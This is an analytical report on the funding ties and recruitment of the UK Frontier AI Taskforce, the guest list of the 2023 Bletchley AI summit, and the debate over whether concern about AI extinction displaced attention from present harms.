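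Open Philanthropy made its $250,000 grant to the University of Cambridge, again through Cambridge in America, to support Krueger's machine learning research over four years. With the money from the other two funds, this brings the amount intended for university research to $1.33 million, or 57 per cent of the total.

The other two grants are harder to trace. Krueger is not among the recipients listed in Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, a $14.5 million round from April 2022 that went largely to university researchers in his field, although that list may be incomplete. He is also not named in the past grants of the Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund*, which advised the EA Foundation on its grants. The Citizens also missed $140,050 that Open Philanthropy gave to another non-profit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, for its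 collaboration with Krueger.

The figure is therefore a fair estimate of how much the movement's funders had put into Krueger's work, but a poor estimate of how much he had received himself. Readers of the article would probably have assumed that the money went to him personally. Research funding can still make an academic dependent on a major funder, since losing that funder may mean losing students and equipment. The funders were also not independent of each other. Tallinn gave $1 million to Krueger's group and $675,000 to the Long-Term Future Fund in the same round.

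Gleave explained the grant by writing that effective altruism had influenced a large fraction of the people working on AI safety, which he regarded as a failure to reach the much larger number of AI researchers outside the movement. He thought university groups like Krueger's could help by recruiting students who had little previous contact with the subject. The grant, one of several that The Citizens held against Krueger, was therefore partly an attempt to make the field less dependent on effective altruists.

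Byline Times also said that effective altruism "centres on the idea of 'earning to give'", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. Bankman-Fried was the most famous example, but effective altruists also recommend "direct work", in which people tackle a problem themselves. One grant write-up from the Center on Long-Term Risk praises a researcher for a successful career in earning to give and for trying to move into direct work. Christiano and Krueger were doing direct work, supported by other people's donations. The dossier more accurately described effective altruism as a movement that was supposedly about doing good in the most logical way.

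### Testing the roster

The charge that the taskforce's advisers thought alike could mean that they shared funders, training or a view of risk. Only a shared view of risk is strictly ideology, though shared funders and training are clues to it. The taskforce's two 2023 progress reports name twelve advisers and researchers, not counting Hogarth and the civil servant who ran the organisation day to day.

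| Person | Role | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Advisory board | Deep learning researcher, founder of Mila |
| Paul Christiano | Advisory board | Alignment researcher, formerly at OpenAI |
| Matt Collins | Advisory board | Deputy national security adviser |
| Anne Keast-Butler | Advisory board | Director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency |
| Alex van Someren | Advisory board | Chief scientific adviser for national security, former venture capitalist |
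| Helen Stokes-Lampard | Advisory board | GP and chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges |
| Matt Clifford | Advisory board (vice-chair) | Start-up investor, chair of ARIA |
| Yarin Gal | Research director | Machine learning researcher at Oxford |
| David Krueger | Research consultant | Machine learning and alignment researcher at Cambridge |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Researcher | AI researcher who paused his PhD to join DSIT |
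| Jade Leung | Recruit announced 30 October | Led OpenAI's work on governing advanced AI |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Recruit announced 30 October | Specialist in AI's social harms, formerly led Twitter's machine learning ethics team |

#### Funders

The Citizens documented close financial ties to the movement's funders only for Christiano and Krueger. Bengio's institute had received the $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy, and the Long-Term Future Fund had given $41,869 to an Oxford PhD student whom Gal supervised. Counting these looser ties, four of the five AI scientists named in September had some connection to the same few donors. This supports the critics' picture of a small world, but it is weak evidence about anyone's opinions. Those donors funded so much of the field that most people in it were only a step or two from their money.

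The taskforce's partner organisations show the same problem. By 30 October it had eleven, at least five of which had received money from Tallinn or Open Philanthropy. Tallinn had given $2.2 million to Christiano's center in 2022 and $1.1 million to Redwood Research, an alignment laboratory, in the first half of 2023. Open Philanthropy had given $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety. But Tallinn had also given $300,000 to the Collective Intelligence Project, which develops new ways for the public to govern technology. Its founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, joined the taskforce on secondment to design social evaluations of AI models, which was quite different work from Redwood's.

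#### Training

The advisory board was professionally mixed. Of its seven members, three came from national security, one was an investor and one, Stokes-Lampard, was a family doctor. Only Bengio and Christiano were AI researchers. The taskforce wanted Stokes-Lampard to speak about uses of AI "on the frontlines of society", and its report cited her experience of how conversational AI affects everyday diagnosis.

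The research staff were more alike. Gal, Krueger and Rajkumar all came from machine learning. The September report did not name most of their colleagues but gave their previous employers. Some had come from DeepMind or Microsoft, and others from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Redwood Research or the Center for AI Safety, all dedicated to making advanced AI safe. No one named in September was a lawyer, a sociologist or a specialist in discrimination. In the same week, the Trades Union Congress launched its own AI taskforce, planning to bring together specialists in law, technology, politics, human resources and the voluntary sector.

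British universities were better represented among the taskforce's staff than among its partners. Gal and Krueger both held posts at British universities, and the taskforce helped the University of Bristol launch a supercomputer for AI research. But none of the eleven partners was a university or the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, so British academics had some reason to feel passed over. Some of them were heard in Parliament, where Hogarth appeared before a Lords committee alongside Jean Innes, the Turing Institute's incoming head, and Neil Lawrence, a machine learning professor at Cambridge.

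#### Views of risk

Some of the taskforce's leading figures did agree that AI might threaten humanity. Hogarth and Bengio had signed the March letter calling for a pause, and Bengio and Krueger had signed the extinction statement in May. The Center for AI Safety, which organised that statement, became one of the taskforce's partners.

The security officials' views on extinction are harder to determine. People can worry about cyber attacks and biological weapons without being longtermists, and Hogarth used these examples in both reports to explain why the taskforce existed. The officials' presence makes it unlikely that the whole board belonged to one movement. But it does little to answer the critics' main complaint, because nobody on the board was known for arguing that present harms should come first. Researchers who focus on present harms count surveillance among them, so they are unlikely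 to have seen the director of GCHQ as their representative.

Chowdhury was the clearest exception. She had run Twitter's ethics team and led a very large public exercise in which volunteers tried to make AI models misbehave. The Frontier AI Taskforce said she would help with its safety infrastructure and with evaluating AI's effects on society. It announced her recruitment two days before the summit, too late for her to have had much influence on the agenda. The Byline Times article appeared the same day, so The Citizens could hardly have counted her.

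Some work on social effects had begun before she arrived. Siddarth and Huang's secondment dated from September, and societal harm was one of four subjects the taskforce planned to demonstrate at Bletchley, along with misuse, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. The government also consulted more widely on *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), its discussion paper for the summit. The paper's eight expert reviewers included Bengio and Christiano, but also Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and well-known sceptic of claims about AI, and Irene Solaiman, who studies AI's social impact. The reviewers only commented on the paper, a much smaller role than advising the taskforce or working for it.

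#### The small numbers

The Citizens wrote of "several adherents" to effective altruism but named two, Christiano and Krueger. They were two of the ten advisers and researchers named in September (20 per cent) and two of the five AI scientists (40 per cent). Their share of all those named fell to 17 per cent when Leung and Chowdhury joined. One or two appointments could change these percentages considerably.

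The dossier made the group look even smaller by calling Krueger "the other expert researcher on the taskforce", after Christiano, which gave the impression that the taskforce had only two researchers and both were effective altruists. The progress report listed Christiano as a member of the board, and the academic it named alongside Krueger was Gal, whom The Citizens did not mention. Most of the research staff were anonymous, so neither the critics nor the government could use the published names to show whether the researchers thought alike.

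### The culture of the AI safety field

Scholarly research on the wider field from which the taskforce recruited gives the charge more support than two CVs can. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors, 2024) treats AI safety as an epistemic culture, meaning a community with its own habits and institutions for deciding what counts as knowledge. It traces how the ideas of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together, and describes four ways in which the culture spreads: career advice and web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

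This makes some of the dossier's smaller details more relevant. Krueger's mentoring for 80,000 Hours matters more than it may seem to beside a million-dollar grant, because career advice is one of the main ways the field passes on its outlook to newcomers. The same applies to Christiano's posts on the movement's platforms. Ahmed's group argued, in a summary of the research published by Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), that members of this community had spread through the technology industry, academia and policy organisations, and so would keep contributing to the global debate about AI.

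Ahmed and colleagues did not examine the parallel communities that work on present harms in any depth, so their research cannot show that safety researchers are more uniform than their critics, who also have favourite journals, shared assumptions and mutual friends. *Contesting AI Safety*, published by Tech Policy Press, goes further and describes the safety community's culture as driving much of today's research and policymaking. Showing that this was true of Britain in 2023 would require evidence of what officials did.

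The definition of the field may also have narrowed the choice of people. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) begin by defining AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include Chowdhury's work on social harms. But they find that safety researchers and organisations often describe their goal as preventing catastrophe from future systems. A government that asked for the leading experts in "AI safety" would tend to get people with that concern, even if no one meant to exclude others.

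Some of the field's own researchers and funders accept part of the charge, which makes it hard to dismiss as a hostile invention. In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), safety researchers were asked what mistakes their community had made. Some said it had been too insular or had too little independent thought, although interviewees differed widely about which mistakes mattered most. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built an intellectual world of their own outside the universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks. Gleave had made much the same point in 2021 when he recommended the grant to Krueger.

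The people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* shared a culture but still disagreed about policy, including whether calls to pause AI development had been helpful. The risk for the taskforce was that advisers from this field might debate how to prevent a catastrophe without anyone asking whether catastrophe was the right priority. A Lords committee later warned the government about groupthink.

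### The officials' defence of their recruitment

Hogarth argued mainly that the necessary skills were extremely rare. When he arrived in June 2023, DSIT had about 1,500 civil servants and only one frontier AI researcher, Rajkumar, who had three years' experience. The government wanted to test the most advanced models itself, because otherwise the companies would be "marking their own homework". It needed people who knew how such models worked, most of whom were at the companies or in a handful of research groups.

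Hogarth (2023) wrote in the second progress report that the hardest part of building the taskforce was persuading leading researchers to join the government. Salaries in machine learning had "ballooned", and the big laboratories could also offer prestige and the chance to learn. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote. That pitch would naturally appeal most to researchers who already thought the mission urgent, and in 2023 many of them were safety researchers who feared a catastrophe. The taskforce may have been unable to recruit leading researchers without hiring people who thought somewhat alike.

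The other argument was that the taskforce had to move quickly. Hogarth described it as a start-up inside government, and he published his first report eleven weeks after it began work, with the summit only eight weeks away. He invited researchers and organisations to apply and asked for help from anyone who could contribute, but recruitment also went through personal contacts. After a trip to the Bay Area, Hogarth thanked AI researchers who had been "telling their network to join". An organisation in a hurry will naturally use such help, but people tend to recommend others like themselves.

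Hogarth's way of measuring progress made it more likely that the taskforce's members would think alike. He added up his team's years of experience in frontier AI research, which rose from three in June to 50 in September and 150 by the end of October. Someone who had spent twenty years studying how automated decisions affect benefit claimants would have added nothing to that total. When Hogarth wrote of expanding "the diversity of people inside government", he meant bringing more AI researchers into a civil service that had almost none. The taskforce did bring in a kind of person who was new to Whitehall, but the critics were comparing its members with the whole range of people who study AI.

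The argument from scarcity justifies the choice of research staff much better than the choice of advisory board. Board members did not need to be able to test a model, as the appointment of a family doctor shows. British universities had plenty of specialists in discrimination and employment, and one could have joined the board in September without slowing the research. The government never publicly explained why it chose a doctor and three security officials but nobody who studied AI's present harms.

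Hogarth also pointed out that the taskforce followed the same rules as the rest of government. DSIT's usual conflict-of-interest policy covered all appointments, its ministers answered to Parliament, and the Treasury controlled the spending. These safeguards deal with money and accountability. Declaring grants and selling shares doesn't change an adviser's opinions, so the rules could not have prevented the like-mindedness that The Citizens complained about.

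The institute's early appointments broadened the staff a little. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, announced two more research directors in February 2024. Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind, where he had led an alignment team, and Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, took charge of research on AI's impact on society. By then the institute had 23 technical researchers and planned to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. Krueger later left Cambridge for Montreal. According to Manifund, a charitable funding site, he is a professor there and runs Evitable, a non-profit that addresses the public about the risks of AI.

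## Who was invited to the Bletchley summit and who was left out

On 30 October 2023, the day Byline Times published its investigation of the taskforce's advisers, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners told Rishi Sunak in an open letter that the Bletchley Park summit, due to open two days later, had marginalised "the communities and workers most affected by AI". The guest list, which the government published the next day, included no trade unions, but it did include several of the best-known organisations working on AI's present harms.

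### The open letter

Three organisations coordinated the letter: the TUC, whose 48 member unions represent 5.5 million workers; Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; and Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy and free expression online. The signatories called the summit "a closed door event" and civil society's involvement "selective and limited". They gave examples of people already harmed, such as workers fired by an algorithm and borrowers unfairly profiled by postcode. They asked Sunak to give the communities most exposed to such harms "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", at Bletchley and in the work that followed.

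The signatories argued that dealing with today's harms would lay the foundations for managing later ones, and they did not ask Sunak to cancel the summit or forget about future risks. They blamed the corporations that were building frontier systems and now wanted to shape the rules, and never mentioned effective altruism. Kate Bell of the TUC complained about "tech bros and politicians". The largest protest against the summit was therefore about companies' access, and it does not directly support the claim that effective altruists had chosen the guests.

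Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* gives the fullest published account of who signed. It names British unions including Unite, Unison, Prospect and the National Union of Journalists. The American, European and international union federations also signed, as did Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International and Big Brother Watch. Two of the individual signatories had recently advised the government. Tabitha Goldstaub had chaired its AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, the Cambridge professor, had been interim chair of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's advisory board until ministers disbanded the board that September.

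Computer Weekly reported that the letter said affected workers and communities had no representation at the summit. The signatories' own words, "marginalised" and "selective", were weaker and more accurate, because some of them were going. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, the coordinators' press release by Cantwell-Corn, lists the AI Now Institute and Mozilla among the signatories. AI Now, a research institute that studies the power of the AI industry, and the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, were both on the guest list, though they could still think that too few others had been invited.

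### The secrecy of the list

The people who wrote the letter had not seen the official list. About two weeks before the summit, Byline Times' *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government’s AI Summit* reported that The Citizens had asked DSIT several times who was coming. The department replied that it was "entirely normal" not to confirm attendees so far in advance. This is reasonable for heads of government, whose movements are a security matter, but it is harder to see why it should apply to universities and charities.

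Ministers had also raised expectations of a broad guest list. Church in Parliament's *Archbishop of York asks about role of civil societies* (2023) records that in June the Archbishop asked in the Lords whether the government would invite civil society as well as business leaders, and that Viscount Camrose promised "a broad church". Camrose also received a written question that month about places for people who had experienced algorithmic harm, and replied that the government was "exploring how best to ensure representation from these groups and others" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The final list included organisations that study such harm, but apparently none made up of people who had suffered it.

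The list includes only organisations that had confirmed they were coming, so a missing organisation could have been invited and declined. When an MP asked for the invitation and attendance lists in November 2023, the UK government referred the MP to the list already published. Two months later a minister said that a more detailed list would follow "in due course", and that the government was still making sure it complied with data protection law. In response to a freedom of information request about the institute's invitation-only conference of November 2024, the government similarly refused to name individual invitees because their names were personal data.

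### Counting the guests

The UK government listed 120 organisations: 46 from academia and civil society, 40 companies and related bodies, 27 foreign governments and 7 multilateral organisations such as the United Nations and the OECD. That is more than the roughly 100 participants it had planned for, but some organisations may have shared a guest. Deborah Raji, a researcher on algorithmic accountability, gave both the University of California, Berkeley and the Mozilla Foundation as her affiliations that week, and the list includes both.

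The government listed more academic and civil-society groups than companies, but it used the category loosely. Seventeen of the 46 groups in it were universities or parts of them, and others were national academies. The category also included ARIA, the government's own research agency, which Clifford chaired, and Cohere for AI, the research arm of a company listed separately among the businesses. Only six of the 46 were based outside Europe and North America.

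No trade union appears in any category. Yet two industry bodies had places, the trade association techUK and the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI laboratories had set up that summer. This is the best evidence for the letter's complaint, because the government accepted that an industry might need collective representation but did not do the same for the people who work with its products.

#### Sorting the 46

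One can also use the list to test whether the government favoured people close to effective altruism over present-harms researchers, although the answer depends on how one sorts the organisations. One reasonable way is to sort them by their main work. An organisation counts as close to effective altruism if it works mainly on catastrophic risk, or funds such work, and also has strong ties to the movement or its donors. It counts as a present-harms organisation if its AI work is mainly about harm caused by existing systems.

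Six organisations then fall on the effective altruist side: Open Philanthropy, the Alignment Research Center, the Center for AI Safety, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Future of Life Institute. Another six work mainly on present harms or on rights: the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Mozilla Foundation and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. The other 34 fit neither description.

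Several of these classifications are debatable. Tallinn helped found the Future of Life Institute, but the institute runs its own campaigns and makes its own grants, including the $769,000 recorded in its *Centre for Long-Term Resilience (Alpenglow Group Limited)*. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience belongs on the list because of Tallinn's early support. The £4 million described in Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* came only in August 2024, nine months after the summit, so that grant alone would not qualify the centre. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, does the kind of work that would place it with the six, but its ties to the movement are less clear.

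RAND, the large American research organisation, is the hardest to classify. It received $5.5 million in April 2023, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation*, and another $10.5 million in October, the month before the summit, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation*. Its president, Jason Matheny, could spend both sums at his discretion, and he put the April money into technology policy training and research. But RAND has many other sponsors and studies subjects ranging from defence to health care, so few people would call it an effective altruist organisation.

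A looser rule would count every organisation known to have taken money from the movement's main donors. That would add RAND, Bengio's institute Mila, the Collective Intelligence Project and the University of Oxford, where Moskovitz had funded the Future of Humanity Institute. A complete search of grant records would probably add more universities. The present-harms group would also grow if it included the institutions of the twelve participants who signed a joint statement during the summit asking for action on existing harms. That would add Berkeley, Stanford, Columbia, the Brookings Institution, the Institute for Advanced Study, Responsible AI UK and a group called RealML.

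| Rule for sorting the 46 | Close to effective altruism | Mainly present harms | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work only | 6 | 6 | 34 |
| Adding known grants from the movement's donors | 10 | 6 | 30 |
| Adding institutions of those who signed the joint statement | 6 | 13 | 27 |
| Adding both | 10 | 13 | 23 |

Under these rules the effective altruist share runs from 13 to 22 per cent, and the present-harms share from 13 to 28 per cent. Either share can be the larger, depending on the rule, but neither is close to a majority. The looser rules also classify institutions more crudely. One grant to one institute is weak evidence about the University of Oxford as a whole, and Berkeley, which houses the Center for Human-Compatible AI, employs researchers in both camps.

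The result also depends on how the government classified organisations. It listed Apollo Research and Conjecture, two London organisations that work on the safety of advanced AI, as companies, along with the Omidyar Group, the philanthropic network of eBay's founder. Counting all three in the first row of the table instead would make that row eight against seven, if Omidyar is placed on the present-harms side because it funds work on technology's social effects.

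A week after the summit, Emran Mian, the senior DSIT official responsible for digital technology, cited the guest list to defend the government. He told MPs that reports of a split between civil society groups worried about the present and technical organisations worried about extinction had been "massively oversold", and that the guests did not fall into one category or the other (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). The list supports him on this narrow point. The effective altruism movement had a much smaller presence at Bletchley than among the taskforce's AI scientists, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, one of the oldest centres in the field, was not listed at all. But Mian was answering a question about organisations that felt left out, and a fair mix of researchers does not address a union's complaint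 about being excluded.

### The statement by twelve participants

The twelve signed their statement on 1 November, the first day of the summit, and the text is in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023). They asked governments to enforce existing laws that applied to AI and to add new ones that would require independent testing at every stage of a system's development and use, make someone legally liable when things went wrong, and let regulators punish offenders. They wanted AI research to be clearly independent of the industry. They also thought that AI safety could not be treated as a purely scientific matter for laboratories, because a system's effects depend on where and on whom people use it.

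The civil-society invitees wrote that, because the government had invited only a small part of civil society, theirs were "the perspectives of a limited few" and could not stand in for those of the communities that AI affects. They asked for more voices, particularly from outside the Global North. The letter of 30 October had made the same complaint from outside the summit, but the invitees had no personal grievance about being left out.

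The signatories ranged from the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that Tallinn had helped to fund, which is hard to reconcile with a simple picture of two hostile camps. The wording probably made agreement easier. The Ada Lovelace Institute introduced the statement as a call to regulate established harms "instead of narrowly focusing on ‘frontier’ models", but the twelve signed a text asking governments to deal with "the full range of risks", including current ones. Someone worried about extinction could support that without conceding anything. The think tank was an exception, since none of the other five organisations close to effective altruism signed, but its signature shows that taking the movement's money did not commit an organisation to neglecting present harms.

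Attending gave the twelve a chance to be heard, but their access was limited. Clifford told the MPs that the second day "had a separate invite list". Sunak chaired a session for allied countries and nine AI developers, at which the companies agreed to let governments test their next models before release. In a parallel session, Donelan met ministers from all 28 countries. Clifford mentioned no civil society guests in either session, and Byline Times had predicted in October, based on the published programme, that there would be none. AI Now had a place at Bletchley, but its executive director, Amba Kak, still described a "complete industry capture of this conversation" in an article excerpted in AI Now's *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited but Meaningful Progress*.

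### Why the list was short

Clifford said attendance was limited to about 100 people because Bletchley Park was small and the government wanted a tightly focused meeting. He admitted to "very tough decisions about invitations" and said the only companies there would be those building the most powerful models, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’*. In UKTN's *AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023), Camrose called the lack of room a "downside of Bletchley Park", but thought it had forced the department to be disciplined about whom it invited.

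The size of the venue is the weaker reason for the limited guest list, since the government chose the venue. FCDO Services' *Scaling the summit* mentions that more than ten temporary structures went up in the grounds, although many may have been for security, catering or the press. The wish for a small meeting is more convincing, because Britain was trying to get the United States and China to sign the same document, which would have been harder in front of a large audience.

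Neither reason explains why no union was among the 100. Frances O'Grady, a Labour peer and former head of the TUC, asked whether the government planned to invite it. Camrose's reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Employment* (2023), did not say yes or no. He thanked trade unionists for their views and looked forward to talking to them after the summit, but wrote that it was "not focused on AI's impact on the labour market and workers' rights", a choice of subject that had, in effect, already excluded them.

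The government did not hold businesses to Clifford's standard, which weakens this defence. *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (UKTN, 2023) counted 34 technology companies among the 40 "industry and related organisations". Some of these companies were far from the frontier of AI models. Arm designs chips, Helsing develops military technology, and Darktrace sells cybersecurity. There may have been good reasons to invite them, but a summit with room for a defence start-up also had room for one person from the TUC. Clifford also told MPs that he regarded bias as a safety risk and that the first day had included sessions on how AI would affect society, to which a union could have contributed. Left Foot Forward, a left-wing news site, pointed out that the Biden administration had included unions in its own AI summit.

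Groups with no quarrel over existential risk were also unhappy. The Next Web (2023) quoted investors and people from smaller AI firms who felt that big technology companies had crowded them out. A week after the summit, a Labour MP told the Commons that the creative industries were "bitterly disappointed", and Scottish National Party MPs complained that the government had excluded the devolved administrations. Donelan replied that the UK government represented the people of Scotland, and that in two days "not everybody could be engaged and attend" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023). Only six of the European Union's 27 member states were on the list. The range of absentees suggests that ministers were rationing seats and put large countries and companies first. They are less likely to have set out to silence one school of AI research.

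### Consultation before the summit

Officials also said that people could make their case without going to Bletchley. The UK government described 24 events before the summit, several of them held with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute, techUK, the Founders Forum and the British Standards Institution. Hundreds of people took part, and ministers went to most of the events. Donelan told the Commons that she and other ministers had held several round tables with the creative industries.

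The government also published a summary of what it had heard, which shows that officials knew of the critics' concerns. Participants had raised discrimination, job losses, disinformation and fraud. Some wanted more social scientists and citizens involved, and some warned that complicated rules could favour the largest companies.

The summary is much less useful for judging whether the arguments had any effect. It attributes no view to anyone and gives no numbers, and officials warned that a point might have come from only one participant. Officials also wrote that participants "broadly agreed with the risks of frontier AI" on the summit's agenda, which nobody outside could check. Trade unions are not among the groups the summary lists. The government published it on 31 October, the day before the summit and about two weeks after the programme came out, when it was too late for anyone to reply.

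Consultation therefore meets only part of the complaint. It gives ministers information, but someone who spoke at a round table in October cannot answer a chief executive in November, talk to a foreign minister over lunch, or see how their evidence was used. The letter's signatories had asked for that kind of presence. But an invitation to Bletchley brought less power than they seemed to think. Only governments signed the declaration, and the companies made their testing commitments at a session with its own guest list. A union official at the first day's round tables could have argued with the people who mattered, but would have had no vote on the result.

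### The AI Fringe and the People's Panel

People without an invitation could go to the AI Fringe, a series of public events in London and elsewhere from 30 October to 3 November. Its organisers wanted to extend the discussion beyond frontier AI and give a platform to groups that seldom had one. It was not a protest meeting, and its final paper had editors from three organisations on the Bletchley guest list (the Ada Lovelace Institute, Responsible AI UK and the AI company Faculty), as well as from Connected by Data, which had helped to coordinate the letter, and the communications firm Milltown Partners. The letter's three coordinators spoke at a separate AI and Society Forum in London on the eve of the summit.

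In the Fringe's paper, the civil society contributors complained of an "absence of public and civil society voices" in decisions about AI. They proposed giving the public a role in the work of DSIT and the new institute, where its involvement would last longer than a two-day meeting. The industry and academic contributors wrote their own chapters, and the editors did not try to reconcile the three groups' views.

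Connected by Data also organised the People's Panel on AI, a small version of a citizens' jury. The Sortition Foundation, which recruits people by lottery, chose the members to reflect the country's mix of ages, ethnic groups, regions and familiarity with AI. In *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023), HVM, the company that ran the discussions, announced a panel of 12, supported by the Mozilla Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and others. Eleven took part, according to JRF's *Let's give people power over AI*. Over four days they went to Fringe events, questioned experts, tried out AI tools and watched the summit on a livestream.

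*People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) reports that the panel's first recommendation was a global governing body for AI. The panel also wanted a British system of governance that "places citizens at the heart of decision making". Its eleven members were too few to show what the country thought, and the campaigners who organised it already believed that the public should have more say. The panel is better evidence that the government could have arranged something similar for the summit itself, since a small charity had found a group of ordinary people and prepared them to discuss AI within a week.

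### Seoul, Paris and Delhi

Britain co-hosted the next summit with South Korea in May 2024, a minister told the Commons (Streetguide, *AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). Civil society had a much smaller place there than at Bletchley. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the participants.

| Participants | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments, including the hosts | 28 | 20 |
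| Multilateral organisations | 7 | 3 |
| Companies and related bodies | 40 | 18 |
| Academic and civil society bodies | 46 | 9 |
| Trade unions | 0 | 0 |

The Seoul summit was smaller than Bletchley, and the number of academic and civil society bodies fell further (by 80 per cent) than the number of companies (by 55 per cent). There were slightly fewer companies than academic and civil society bodies at Bletchley, but twice as many in Seoul. The Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi research body that builds its own AI models, accounts for part of this shift because it was counted as academia at Bletchley and as industry in Seoul.

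The organisers left out groups on both sides of the argument about risk, which suggests that effective altruists did not control the invitations. AI Now, Mozilla and the Algorithmic Justice League were missing, and so were Open Philanthropy, the Center for AI Safety and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The Ada Lovelace Institute and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit co-founded by Rumman Chowdhury, were there to speak about present harms, and the Future of Life Institute and Concordia AI were there to speak about catastrophic ones.

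The summits in Paris in February 2025 and Delhi in February 2026 had other hosts and much broader subjects, so they are a less useful test of British choices. The Paris closing statement listed civil society among the participants from more than 100 countries and covered human rights, gender equality and linguistic diversity as well as safety. Britain and the United States refused to sign it. Computer Weekly reported that, according to a spokesperson for Keir Starmer, Britain joined such initiatives only when they served its national interest. India called the Delhi meeting the AI Impact Summit and focused it on development and wider access to AI. A large conference can admit far more campaigners than Bletchley did, but attendance falls far short of the equal seat at the table that the signatories had asked Sunak for.

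## Whether concern about extinction drew attention from present harms

Campaigners wanted places at Bletchley largely because they expected ministers to neglect present harms without them. The prime minister's attention, research funding and parliamentary time are limited. If the government devotes them to preventing a remote catastrophe, it will do less about biased decisions, surveillance and unfair treatment at work. Even someone who thinks the catastrophe is possible can object that harms already happening should come first.

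### The case that present harms lost out

On the eve of the summit, Damini Satija, who headed the Algorithmic Accountability Lab at Amnesty International, said that "speculative discourses" about existential threats should not lead the meeting at the expense of people whose rights AI was already harming. She was partly responding to Sunak, who had just cited pursuing benefit fraudsters as a public-sector use of AI. Satija recalled that the Department for Work and Pensions had tried similar technology and unfairly subjected disabled people to fraud investigations. Dutch tax officials had used a discriminatory system to look for fraudulent child-benefit claims, and its victims were still waiting for justice.

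Nicole Wheeler, a microbiology and computing researcher at Birmingham, cited two cases from abroad in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*. A Michigan algorithm falsely accused more than 30,000 people of benefit fraud between 2013 and 2015, and an Australian one accused around 400,000 between 2015 and 2019. These cases strongly support the critics, because Sunak had dwelt on what AI might do one day and then presented detecting benefit fraud as an advantage of AI, when that use had already gone badly wrong.

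ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, made a similar point about surveillance. While Sunak prepared to lead the world on AI safety, his policing minister was pressing police forces to double their use of retrospective facial recognition and to use live cameras more widely. The government's biometrics commissioner had called Britain an "omni-surveillance" society. But this example fits the displacement argument poorly, because ministers were aware of facial recognition and wanted police to use it more. They would probably have wanted this even if Sunak had never heard of existential risk.

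Mike Cook, a computer scientist at King's College London, said that talk of terrorism, chemical weapons and extinction only distracted people from risks "happening right now". In Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit a ‘historic moment’ or largely symbolic* (2024), Lulu Shi of Oxford's education department called the focus on extinction dangerous because it drew debate away from surveillance technologies that were already punishing marginalised groups.

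Others worried about economic power. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported on a panel at the Royal Society the day before Sunak's speech, where Gina Neff of Cambridge warned that a few firms with advanced AI might dictate the terms of the economy. She said this was not up for discussion at Bletchley. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which made generative models, complained of attention to "a small basket of speculative risks" and wanted competition to be a priority. His company had a commercial interest in this, but Neff made much the same point without one.

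#### AlgorithmWatch's argument about method

Most of these critics thought concern about extinction drew attention from present harms because time was limited. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) argued that longtermist reasoning makes this almost inevitable. The paper was written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the effects of automated systems and says it takes long-term risks seriously.

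A longtermist who compares two policies multiplies each one's chance of success by the number of lives at stake. If a trillion people might live in the future, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would count for as much as saving a million people today, and few measures against biased welfare decisions could compete with that. Loi and colleagues accept that research on near-term accountability and on long-term safety could in principle inform each other, but they think this stops being possible once one side calculates this way, because "one framework is designed to override the other". Rights are even harder to include in the comparison, since a person's dignity is not a quantity that can be weighed against a trillion lives.

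Loi and colleagues also distrust the probability estimates, because surveys of experts about an unprecedented machine give only personal judgements, not observed frequencies like those from repeated coin tosses. The method may also favour dangers that are easy to model. Human rights violations could erode democracy, and weakened democracies could fail to cooperate against a threat to civilisation. Loi and colleagues consider this path to collapse about as plausible as one involving misaligned AI, yet longtermists give it far less attention.

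This is a serious objection to the strictest kind of longtermism, but it applies to the British government only if ministers or their advisers reasoned that way. Sunak never counted future generations in his public case. He argued that an unlikely event would have terrible consequences, which is also why governments prepare for pandemics. The paper's main evidence about money is the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research. That was private money, and its donors might not otherwise have spent it on addressing bias.

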